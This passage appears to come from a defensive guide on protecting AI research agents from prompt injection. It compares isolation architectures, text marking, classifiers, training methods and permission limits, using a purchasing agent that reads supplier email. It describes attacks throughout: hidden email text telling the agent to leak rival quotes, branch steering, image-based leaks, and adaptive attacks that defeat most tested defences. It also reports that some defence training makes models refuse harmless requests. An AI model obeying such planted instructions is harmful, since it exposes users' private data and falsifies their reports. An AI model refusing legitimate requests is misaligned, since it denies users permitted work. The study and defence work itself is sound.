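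In the security tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with its checks on. These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, including attacks that altered the agent's text without changing its actions or exposing private data. That exclusion is reasonable for a study of hijacked actions, but a purchasing manager who relies on the text would count a false price as a successful attack.

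CaMeL's completion figures vary between studies. Its developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the released code and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks.

Part of CaMeL's low attack rate in *MetaPermit* (2026) came from agents that did very little. In the paper's tests, which used the model MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL blocked the attack but failed to do the user's task in 5,581 cases. In 4,706 of these, the agent had made at most two tool calls before it stopped, often because the model hadn't produced a complete program.

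All three papers propose rival defences, which gave the researchers little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. The low completion rates may reflect a poor fit between CaMeL and a particular model more than a flaw in the design. A company considering CaMeL would need to measure completion rates with its own model and tasks.

Completion rates can also make isolation look worse than it is. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that agents without such defences often ask a person to approve each consequential action, and that benchmarks usually ignore this. Using o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies in advance and can plan around them.

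### A hostile email reaches the supplier agent

Suppose the purchasing team rebuilds the supplier agent with a planner, a quarantined reader and label checks. A current supplier then emails an offer of €4.10 for a part, with hidden text meant to make the agent send competitors' quotes to the supplier's web server.

1. The planner receives the team's standing request and its list of approved suppliers. It writes a program that fetches each supplier's mail, extracts any new price and delivery date, compares them with the last order, and saves a report.
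2. The controller fetches the email and labels it as untrusted. Its permitted readers are the team and the supplier that sent it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email, including the hidden text. It may try to obey, but it can't open a web page and nobody has given it the rival quotes. **The instruction loses its effect at this step.** The program accepts only a number and a date, so the model can't pass the instruction on either.
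4. The program adds the price and date to the report and saves it in a folder that only the team can open. The policy allows this, although both values are untrusted.

If the planner had opened the email itself, as FIDES permits, nothing would have stopped the hostile instruction until the agent tried to make the web request. The policy check would then have blocked the request, because the supplier is not permitted to read its rivals' quotes.

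A false price gets through all four steps. The hidden text might make the quarantined model return €3.60 instead of €4.10, or the supplier might state a price it doesn't intend to honour. In both cases, the supplier agent follows its program, no policy check fails, and the manager sees an attractive offer. *SPA* (2026) argues more generally that an attack on the values in a plan needs no instruction.

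The price still has its untrusted label when it reaches the report, so the program can at least print "supplier's claim, not checked" beside it until someone finds a matching invoice or signed quote. Luo and colleagues tried a related method in their web experiments, tagging evidence with its source. The tags did not reduce the quality of the research, but an attacker could get around them by spreading the planted material over several sites.

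The team might prefer a written summary of each email instead of just a number and a date. A summary would give the supplier more opportunity for an attack, since the supplier's email could get the quarantined model to include a link or an image. If that model had also read the rival quotes, the image could leak them, as in EchoLeak. The quarantined model should therefore read only one supplier's mail at a time, and the program should remove links and images from whatever it returns.

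### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

The weekly supplier report suits a fixed program because the team asks the same questions every Friday. Open-ended research doesn't, because later searches depend on what the agent finds. In Anand's example from Microsoft, the agent looked into a product feature only because a sales report had mentioned it, and no program written beforehand would have included that search.

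Luo and colleagues think CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs have a basic limit, in that they can protect actions such as sending the report but not the direction of the research. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent with a strictly fixed plan may keep repeating a failed call because it can't respond to the error.

The AgentDojo results are inconclusive. The workspace tasks are the most like the supplier agent's, but only 5% of them depend on what the agent reads. On the more open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), GPT-4o under attack completed far fewer with every defence tested than with none, although most of the defences had caused no such drop on AgentDojo.

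The conflict is more serious when the user's request leaves more open. *Trident* (2026) separates requests that leave some of the plan to outside content from those that leave all of it. For example, "Deal with the delivery problems in this week's supplier mail" sets the topic and the senders, while "Do whatever the supplier's email asks" sets only where to look. With the second kind of request, no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker wants. A team can therefore make an agent easier to protect by writing narrower requests.

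Researchers have proposed several ways to let an agent adapt its plan without handing control to outside text.

#### Restricted answers

FIDES can let the planner see an answer if it is short enough to be harmless. Suppose a user asks the agent to schedule a meeting if anyone has requested one by email. The planner queries the quarantined model for such a request and sees only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the calendar tool uses them without showing them to the planner. A hostile email could cause a false yes and an unwanted meeting, but it couldn't make the agent do anything else. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the completion rates above don't show how much it would help.

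The supplier agent's planner could have each email classified as reporting a price change, a delay, an insolvency or something else, and prepare follow-up research for the first three. The weakness is that an unexpected development gets no follow-up unless a person reads the email, even though it may be the most useful thing in the week's mail.

Preparing for every possibility also makes plans very large. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to write every branch before seeing the screen. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

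Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker could push the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, which they call branch steering. In one test, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement led the agent to a hostile website, because closing cookie notices was a legitimate part of its plan. At the manufacturer, if the plan included dropping insolvent suppliers, a supplier could attempt branch steering by posting a false report that a competitor was insolvent.

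#### A separate reader for each source

In the map-reduce pattern, a hostile document can corrupt only the answer about itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices. A model examines each file separately and returns yes or no, and the agent emails the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker could get a hostile file wrongly included, but could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice.

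This works well for a research agent that asks the same question of many sources. It requires an extra model call for each document. Each reader processes only one document, so the component that combines the answers has to find contradictions between emails from short fields such as prices and dates. It should also group the answers by supplier so that a supplier can't outvote its rivals by sending ten emails.

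#### Replanning within limits

Two systems from November 2026 let the planner revise its plan but limit what can influence the revision.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, studied systems in which a planner gives subtasks to several agents, any of which may be hostile. When an agent fails at a subtask, it must choose a reason from a fixed list instead of explaining the failure in its own words. Each reason permits only certain repairs to the plan, and software then checks the repaired plan against the original policies.

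With two versions of GPT-5.6, Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks, while 35.0% and 47.8% failed against an undefended system. Kaer completed about 65% of tasks when there was no attack. ControlValve, an earlier defence that confines replanning to a policy set at the start, completed 54.3% and 34.3%. Most attacks that succeeded against Kaer went through the agents' ordinary outputs, which its basic design doesn't verify.

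Kaer revises a plan only after a failure. It could help the supplier agent find another source when a web page fails to load, but it would not let the agent follow up on an interesting fact in a page that loaded normally.

*Trident* comes closer to what open-ended research needs. It uses three models: one plans, one reads outside text, and one writes the security policies from trusted information alone. The planner may ask the reading model questions with a fixed set of answers. Software measures the information in those answers in bits and counts it against an influence budget, β. It counts other signals an attacker could trigger, such as failed queries and refused actions, against a feedback budget, σ. With the user's inputs and the models' randomness held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions. The developers proved this limit and checked the proof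 by computer.

A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among four options uses two. With β = 6 and σ = 2, an attacker who controlled everything the agent read could choose among at most 2⁸ = 256 sequences. But a research session uses up bits quickly. If the supplier agent asked one four-option question about each of 20 emails, it would need 40 bits, which allows about a trillion sequences. In a long session, the limit on sequences therefore gives little protection, and security depends mostly on the policy that every action must pass.

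In Trident's main example of such a policy, a user asks the agent to handle a caterer's emailed invoice. A hostile line in the email gives new bank details, but the agent may pay only an account in the company's vendor records, and at most $5,000. The email can still influence which of three approved vendors gets paid and how much, up to the limit. A user who expects a smaller bill can lower the limit in the request.

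The developers tested Trident on 45 tasks that require the agent to read untrusted content. Depending on the model, it completed 54% to 74% of them under attack, a higher average than CaMeL, FIDES or the other defences tested. When a person reviewed the actions that the policies did not cover, none of the tested attacks succeeded. These are good results for tasks of this kind, but they concern actions such as payments and messages. A planted document could still influence which questions the planner asks, within the allowed answers.

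#### Reading freely, with fewer tools afterwards

The planner can also read outside text in full and then lose access to risky tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that this stops certain simple injections, as long as the agent never gets the tools back. But in web research, the risky tool is often the one the agent needs most. An agent that loses web access after reading its first supplier email can't look up anything the email mentions.

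Labels cause a similar problem because each new source can only make them stricter, so after a few rounds an agent may have no permitted action left. *APPA* (2026) proposes that the system then look for a permitted way to continue instead of abandoning the task.

In Prudentia, a person can vouch for untrusted text before the planner reads it, and the planner then treats it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of approving ten actions. With the model o4-mini, Kolluri and colleagues found that Prudentia needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES over the whole benchmark (19.2 versus 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). This approach depends on the person judging the text correctly. Hidden text in an email could pass the review unless the system showed the person every word the planner would read.

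#### Splitting the supplier agent's work

The purchasing team could divide the work between two agents. An isolated agent would produce the weekly report from the mailbox, calendar and drive, using a fixed program and restricted answers. A second agent would handle open-ended questions, such as which foundries have opened in the region, and could access the public web but none of the team's private sources. Hostile web pages could still slant its findings, but it would have no quotes to leak. A team member would have to start each open-ended search and should leave target prices and other private facts out of the request. If the isolated agent later used the findings, it would have to treat them as outside text.

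## Marking, filtering and training the model to ignore outside instructions

A company that buys a research agent usually can't rebuild it around a separate planner and reader, and that design doesn't suit open-ended research. Developers have therefore looked for ways to make a single model less likely to follow instructions in the emails it reads. These measures stop many attacks, but some can still succeed.

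### Cleaning the text

The simplest measure is to remove text that a person wouldn't see, such as the hidden instructions in Gibney's test email. Software can work out how an email would appear on screen and pass only the visible words to the agent. It doesn't judge what the text means, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

Cleaning should also remove copies of the markers that separate messages, such as Harmony's reserved tokens. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts a filter in front of the model that deletes such markers from outside text, so an email can't use them to end its own message and start one that appears to come from the user. Text that merely resembles a marker can still get past the filter and mislead a model.

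Stripping out hidden text leaves visible instructions in place, such as a paragraph on page nine of an attachment that nobody opens. Hidden text by itself is also weak evidence of an attack, since many marketing emails contain a harmless hidden line that supplies the inbox preview.

### Marking outside text

Spotlighting changes outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2024, describes three versions. In each, the developer explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells the model not to obey the marked text.

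The researchers tested them on 1,000 synthetic documents containing simple injections. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo when it summarised the documents.

| Method | What happens to the outside text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | About 50% to 60% |
| Delimiting | A special symbol marks its start and end | About half the undefended rate |
| Datamarking | A special character replaces every space | 3.1% |
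| Encoding | Software converts it into a code such as base64 | 0.0% |

Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language tasks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting, partly because an attacker who learned which symbols the developer used could add them to the planted text.

Google later tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by disrupting how the model splits familiar attack phrases into tokens. If so, the markers do more to garble known phrases than to identify the text's source, and they may help less against attacks that don't use those phrases.

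### Screening with classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of ordinary text and known injections. It scores each incoming text, and the system blocks or sets aside anything above a threshold. A company can add a classifier without changing the agent.

Most classifiers receive the email but not the user's request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) illustrates the problem with 4,200 pairs of constructed business emails, each pair differing in one clause. One email claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, while the other made a plain request. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 at telling the two kinds of email apart, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

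The test was difficult for the classifiers because the emails contained none of the phrases they were trained to detect. But attackers can avoid those phrases too, and no classifier can determine from an email alone whether a claim of permission is true. The emails behind EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's filters, and the invented metric in Luo and colleagues' study contained no instruction for a classifier to detect.

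### Training on separate instructions and data

StruQ pairs its filter with a model that receives instructions in one channel and outside text in a separate data channel, with reserved markers between them. Chen and colleagues trained the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data channel, where the correct answer ignored that instruction.

StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to below 2%. It did less well against automated attacks. On a Llama model, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack that used a language model to write injections, but only from 97% to 58% for one that used the target model's internal calculations. StruQ is not yet fully secure, according to the paper.

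In October 2024 the same lead researcher and others published a successor. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's model learned what a good answer looks like but never saw a bad one. SecAlign shows the model both, and training minimises this quantity:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) ÷ p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before this training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good answer, which responds to the user, and halves that of the bad one, which follows the attacker, the loss falls to 0.626 when β is 0.1. Both changes reduce the loss.

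SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0% and of most automated ones to below 10%. Chen and colleagues reported almost no loss of usefulness, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) later found some loss with both StruQ and SecAlign. It also reported attack success scores of 0.92 to 1.00 in some of its tests of StruQ.

SecAlign's developers found a bigger problem when they tested it on agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks without the defence and 6.2% with it. In training, every simulated injection came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent was often the user's request.

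Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the simulated injections at the beginning and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. On AgentDojo, the new Llama model completed 84.5% of tasks, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The gain in completed tasks is unexplained and did not appear in the other models tested. The results for Qwen3.6-27B are probably more typical. Its task completion rate fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, and the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

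### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, April 2024) extends the idea to several levels, like the ranking in Harmony. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that agrees with the higher-ranked ones and ignore one that conflicts with them.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" uses separate training examples for lower-ranked instructions that agree with higher-ranked ones and for those that conflict. When the instructions agree, it splits a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, places the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trains the model to satisfy all of them. When they conflict, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

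Training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust on the main tests and up to 34% more robust against types of attack left out of the training. The model also refused harmless requests more often on two tests where those requests were designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

For web pages and other tool results, the model was trained on a simpler rule, which was to ignore every instruction. That rule is safe for search results but awkward for business email, where the agent should act on some directions, such as a notice that a new price list has replaced the old one.

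*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking by using five levels and treating violations near the top as more serious. But extra levels help only if the software labels the text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once text has a privileged label, the model's training gives that text more influence. In SearchLeak, the attacker's words arrived as the user's own prompt, so they would have had this added influence.

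### Checking what caused an action

A defence can wait until the agent proposes an action and then test whether the user's request or the retrieved text caused it, instead of inspecting the text itself.

MELON, a defence from 2025, runs the agent twice (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The first run uses the user's request, and the second replaces it with a neutral request to summarise the retrieved material. If the agent proposes the same tool call in both runs, something in the retrieved material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm.

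*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) runs a similar test at each step. It repeats the step with the same history but replaces the outside text with versions that keep the facts and weaken anything that works as a command. If the agent still proposes roughly the same tool call, the user's request supports it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard blocks it.

AttriGuard suits a research agent better than a fixed plan does, because the agent can still use facts it finds. In tests on two benchmarks and four models, it stopped every fixed attack. It reduced the agent's usefulness by about 3% and doubled its token use. CaMeL also stopped every fixed attack in these tests, but it reduced usefulness by about 20% and used five times as many tokens.

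Two kinds of attack that matter to the purchasing team are outside AttriGuard's scope. The first changes only the text the agent writes, so a supplier could still slant the report. The second works when the user tells the agent to follow outside text, for example by asking it to do everything on a list that an outsider can edit.

### How models judge who is speaking

All of these measures except cleaning depend on how a model interprets text that the attacker writes. Marks and role labels are meant to tell the model where each passage came from, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models also infer this from how the passage is written.

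Researchers placed the same passages of ordinary web text in messages labelled as coming from the system, the user, the model's reasoning, the assistant or a tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across labels, the probe could learn only from the label's effect on that activity.

The researchers then labelled text written by real users as tool results, but the labels alone did not determine how the probes classified it. Across four open models, the probes gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

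Mistaking the planted command for user text also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command looked least like user text inside the model to 70% in the group where it looked most like it.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known attacks mainly because they have memorised what those attacks look like. This fits Google's finding about Spotlighting and the shortcut that SecAlign's model learned. It would explain why a defence can do very well on a published set of attacks and fail on new ones. But the models they tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may keep track of sources better.

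Even when memorising attacks works as a defence, it can make a model refuse legitimate requests. For example, a model that has learned to distrust requests to upload files may also refuse when the user makes one.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers had tested most of these defences with fixed collections of attacks, or with automated attacks that took no account of the defence. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Ten of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks.

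The researchers attacked each defence with whichever of four methods they thought most likely to work. The first used the target model's internal calculations to guide the attack, the second trained an attacking model by rewarding success, the third repeatedly varied its most promising attempts, and the fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
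|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Below 2% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Adaptive attacks also got past three classifiers (Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON failed to stop 76% of attacks designed without knowledge of it and 95% of those designed with that knowledge. The tasks differed, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

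Nasr and colleagues say they tested Spotlighting with delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so their result doesn't settle how well datamarking or encoding would resist attacks.

The attackers also had advantages that a supplier would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the classifiers received the classifier's score after each attempt. A supplier who emails the manufacturer normally can't see what the agent does. But human attackers succeeded in every case tested, even with limited information, and an attacker can practise on a separate account if the company uses a commercial agent. Radware developed its reliable attack on ChatGPT's research agent through that kind of repeated testing.

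AttriGuard appeared after this study, and its developers tested it with an attack adapted from Nasr and colleagues' method. On Gemini 2.5, 6.6% of the attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences in the test. This is the most encouraging result for a defence of this type, but it comes from the developers' own test, and they acknowledge that there is no proof that AttriGuard is robust.

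### Can training make the risk tolerable?

The 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* accepts the main criticism. It says the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, citing Nasr and colleagues, and that prompt injection "is not solved". Its case for training is that a protected model costs nothing extra to run, stays resistant on new tasks and can be combined with other defences. It also expects training against stronger attacks to improve resistance, and cites newer work such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, which automates the search for attacks.

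Nasr and colleagues leave open the possibility that better training could work. They note that in image recognition, training made models robust only when developers generated strong attacks during training. Meta-SecAlign's model was trained only on simple, fixed attacks. The failures of 2025 are therefore stronger evidence against training on fixed attacks than against training in general.

David C and Beurer-Kellner et al. prefer instead to limit what a model can do once an injection succeeds. They welcome a lower attack success rate but don't think it can justify giving the agent dangerous abilities.

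Part of the disagreement is about how many chances an attacker gets. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A hundred emails therefore give the attacker a 63% chance if q is 1%, and a 1% chance if q is 0.01%. Training could make an agent safe enough for some uses if it reduced q to 0.01% against attackers who adapt, but none of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested came close to that rate.

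Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think both sides rely too much on separating instructions from data. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent has to determine whether the approval is real, not whether the email is an instruction. A system that isolates the email completely will ignore the approval even if it is genuine.

They support this with a short proof. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can, but the approval is genuine in one and invented by an attacker in the other. The agent must then act with the same probability, p, in both. The attack succeeds with probability p, and the agent wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

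The researchers acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such pairs of situations always exist. If the agent can look up approvals in a record that outsiders can't edit, the two situations no longer look the same. The argument is therefore a reason to give the agent better ways to check claims rather than train it to be more suspicious.

The experiments also suggest that training can make some decisions worse. A user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should not have replied to any of them. An ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and the version with SecAlign training replied to 88.2%. In another test, neither model carried out any of the planted instructions, but the ordinary one reported 89.8% of them as suspicious and the trained one only 54.6%. A purchasing team would want to know that a supplier had planted instructions,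 even if the agent ignored them. Both tests used a single model family.

A single successful injection against the supplier agent could expose every rival quote, so the team shouldn't rely on marking, filtering or training to protect those quotes. But isolation doesn't stop a false price from getting into the report, so a model that notices and reports odd claims adds protection that the architecture lacks.

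### What to add first

These measures make most sense after the team has closed the exits it can do without and separated reading from deciding where the work allows it. The cheapest and most predictable should come first:

1. **Clean the text.** Remove invisible text and copies of the model's message markers. The person who checks an email then sees the same words as the model.
2. **Check the labels.** Confirm that emails, files and chat messages reach the model as tool results and never as part of the user's message. Prefer a model whose training covers the ranking of sources.
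3. **State the limits of the request.** Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a colleague's email that mixed an authorised task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, two of three models stopped sending them, and the third went from 65% to 12%. Nobody was attacking the agents in this test.
4. **Mark outside text.** Datamarking is a reasonable choice if the company writes the agent's prompts. The team should first try it on real supplier emails, since price tables and part numbers may suffer.
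5. **Check the cause of each action.** This is worth the extra tokens if the agent can open web pages, send messages or change records. It adds little for an agent that only writes text.
6. **Add a classifier.** It can block crude attacks and alert the team to attempts, but someone must have time to review what it flags.

When a vendor hosts the agent, the team controls only the third step and perhaps the sixth, but it can ask the vendor about the others. Adding several classifiers is not a substitute, because Nasr and colleagues' attacks also got past combinations of them.

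The classifier comes last because of its false alarms. Nasr and colleagues found that classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and would raise many more if they had to catch subtler attacks. Suppose the purchasing team receives 2,000 emails a week, two of them hostile, and the classifier catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In an average week it would flag about 20 genuine emails and two hostile ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be real.

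If the agent dropped everything the classifier flagged, those 20 emails would be missing from the weekly report, and the team would be unlikely to notice. The agent should list each flagged email, with its sender, in a separate part of the report so that someone can read it. The team also has to keep the list short. If a supplier's ordinary price list sets off the filter every Friday, staff will soon approve that supplier's emails without reading them.

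## Limiting permissions and deciding what a person must approve

An agent that obeys a hostile email can do only what its tools and connectors permit. Permissions therefore limit the damage when marking, filtering and training fail. A company can often change permissions even if it can't change the model or the product's design.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for an agent's permissions, based on three properties:

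- **[A]** "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs", such as emails from strangers.
- **[B]** "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data", such as a mailbox.
- **[C]** "An agent can change state or communicate externally", for example by deleting a meeting or opening a web page.

Meta says that until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. An agent that needs all three should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to check them.

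The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but [C] is broader than his condition that an agent can send data out, because it also covers changes to records. In Meta's hypothetical example, an assistant called Email-Bot receives a spam email telling it to forward the user's private mail. The developer could remove [A] by letting Email-Bot read only mail from trusted senders, remove [B] by giving it no access to real data, or restrict [C] by letting it send only to trusted recipients or send only drafts that a person has checked.

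The supplier agent has all three properties. The team can't remove [A], because the agent's job is to read suppliers' mail, or [B], because the agent needs the private quotes to compare offers. That leaves [C] as the only one to remove. The team can work this out from a list of the agent's tools, without estimating how easily an email could fool the model.

The rule has gaps. Meta says it doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's response, so an agent with only [A] can comply and still give the purchasing manager a false price. An agent with only [B] and [C] also complies but can still leak private facts, as the MosaicLeaks agents did through ordinary search queries, with no hostile text involved. The rule applies to one session at a time, but a saved memory or an old report can carry outside text into the next one.

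### Separate sessions for mail and the web

The team could split private work from web research, as described earlier, even if its agent has no isolated reader. It would run two sessions and give the private one no web tool, so a hostile email could not make that session send a web request.

The drawback of separate sessions is that the agent can't look up a firm as soon as it finds the name in an email. Sharing a memory between the sessions would undo the separation. For a web research assistant, Meta suggests a browser with no saved logins and little private information beyond the user's request.

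Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. The agent starts on the web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The supplier agent could read known suppliers' websites first and the mailbox afterwards. Any hostile text from a website would still be in its context when it read the mail, so that text could still distort the report, although the quotes would be harder to leak.

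### Narrower connectors

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends looking at what each connector can do, because searching a service, changing its records and sending messages from it carry different risks.

A read-only connector stops an injection from deleting meetings, changing renewal dates or sending mail. But it also stops the agent from drafting replies, and the supplier agent needs write access to at least the folder where it saves the report. A read-only agent can still leak data if it has a web tool. An update might add write actions to a connector that had none, so OpenAI advises keeping new actions unavailable until someone reviews them.

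Removing a tool is safer than telling the model not to use it, because a hostile email can't make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail connector with a mode in which the agent can file, label and draft messages but doesn't receive the five tools that send them.

The tools that remain can still do harm. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four kinds of permission check on 33 harmful variations of tool calls.

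| Check | Harmful variations allowed |
|---|---|
| The tool is on an approved list | 27 |
| Basic checks on details such as the recipient | 18 |
| Stricter checks on the same details | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task, with a rule on confidential data | 1 |

The researchers also tested the task-based check with two small Qwen models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but the check let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks were fixed, so a determined attacker might do better. The main remaining danger was a permitted action with false content, such as a false report saved in the right place. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further checks on tool calls can't remove this danger.

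Giving the agent access to less of the mailbox reduces what a successful injection can reach. The team could limit it to one folder of supplier mail from the past 90 days, which would exclude login codes, personnel matters and most strangers' messages. The agent would then miss older agreements and anything filed in the wrong place. The quotes would still be at risk, because they are in the folder the agent needs.

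Each connector should also have its own credentials. Niu and colleagues found that OpenClaw-like agents use one set for all outgoing calls, so an instruction from one source can be carried out with access meant for another. In their tests on 406 tasks, a hardened version of OpenClaw reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 22% with or without the hardening, so the benefit of removing features depends on the model.

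### Fewer places to send data

An allowlist of websites would stop the agent from sending a quote directly to an unknown server, the method used in ShadowLeak. It would also stop the agent from visiting a new supplier's website, which is a serious loss for open-ended research. An allowlist can also fail, as one did in EchoLeak, where an approved site forwarded the data.

Meta suggests a less restrictive rule for a travel assistant that lets it open only web addresses that trusted sources return, not ones it wrote itself. This blocks the usual way of leaking private data, which is to put it in an address. The agent can still open pages from a trusted search service, but the rule doesn't stop private data from leaking through the search query.

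Even an approved recipient can receive the wrong data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the file's name doesn't show that it contains the full rows.

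The user's app should display images and links as plain text, so that the browser doesn't request an image automatically and the user can't click a link by mistake. The report then loses its charts from the web and its clickable citations. The team should remove web addresses from both the screen and saved reports, because saved files may be checked automatically, as in ReLeak.

For email, Considus' connector records where each address appeared. The agent can write to an address from a message's sender, recipient or reply fields, but not to one that appeared only in the body or an attachment. This stops an email from redirecting invoices to an unfamiliar address in its text. It also blocks a genuine new contact until the user adds the address to a settings file that the agent can't change.

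The rule still lets the agent reply to the person who sent the hostile email, because that address was in the sender field. A supplier could therefore receive a rival's quote. Preventing that requires checking the data as well as the address, either with labels like those in FIDES or by having a person review it.

### What providers offered in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so no live web request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI first offered the mode to large organisations and extended it to personal and smaller business accounts in June.

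According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off agent mode, file downloads and Deep Research, and ChatGPT may not display images. A company that had connected Deep Research to its mail would lose its research agent. Staff could still ask ChatGPT ordinary questions about data in connected apps if an administrator left those apps on.

In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable apps. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid untrusted apps and any write actions whose results an outsider might see. It considers reading from trusted apps less risky but still recommends caution. It also warns that data could leak through the apps that remain enabled, and that hostile text could still cause a wrong answer. On personal and smaller business accounts, the user can switch the mode off for a single chat.

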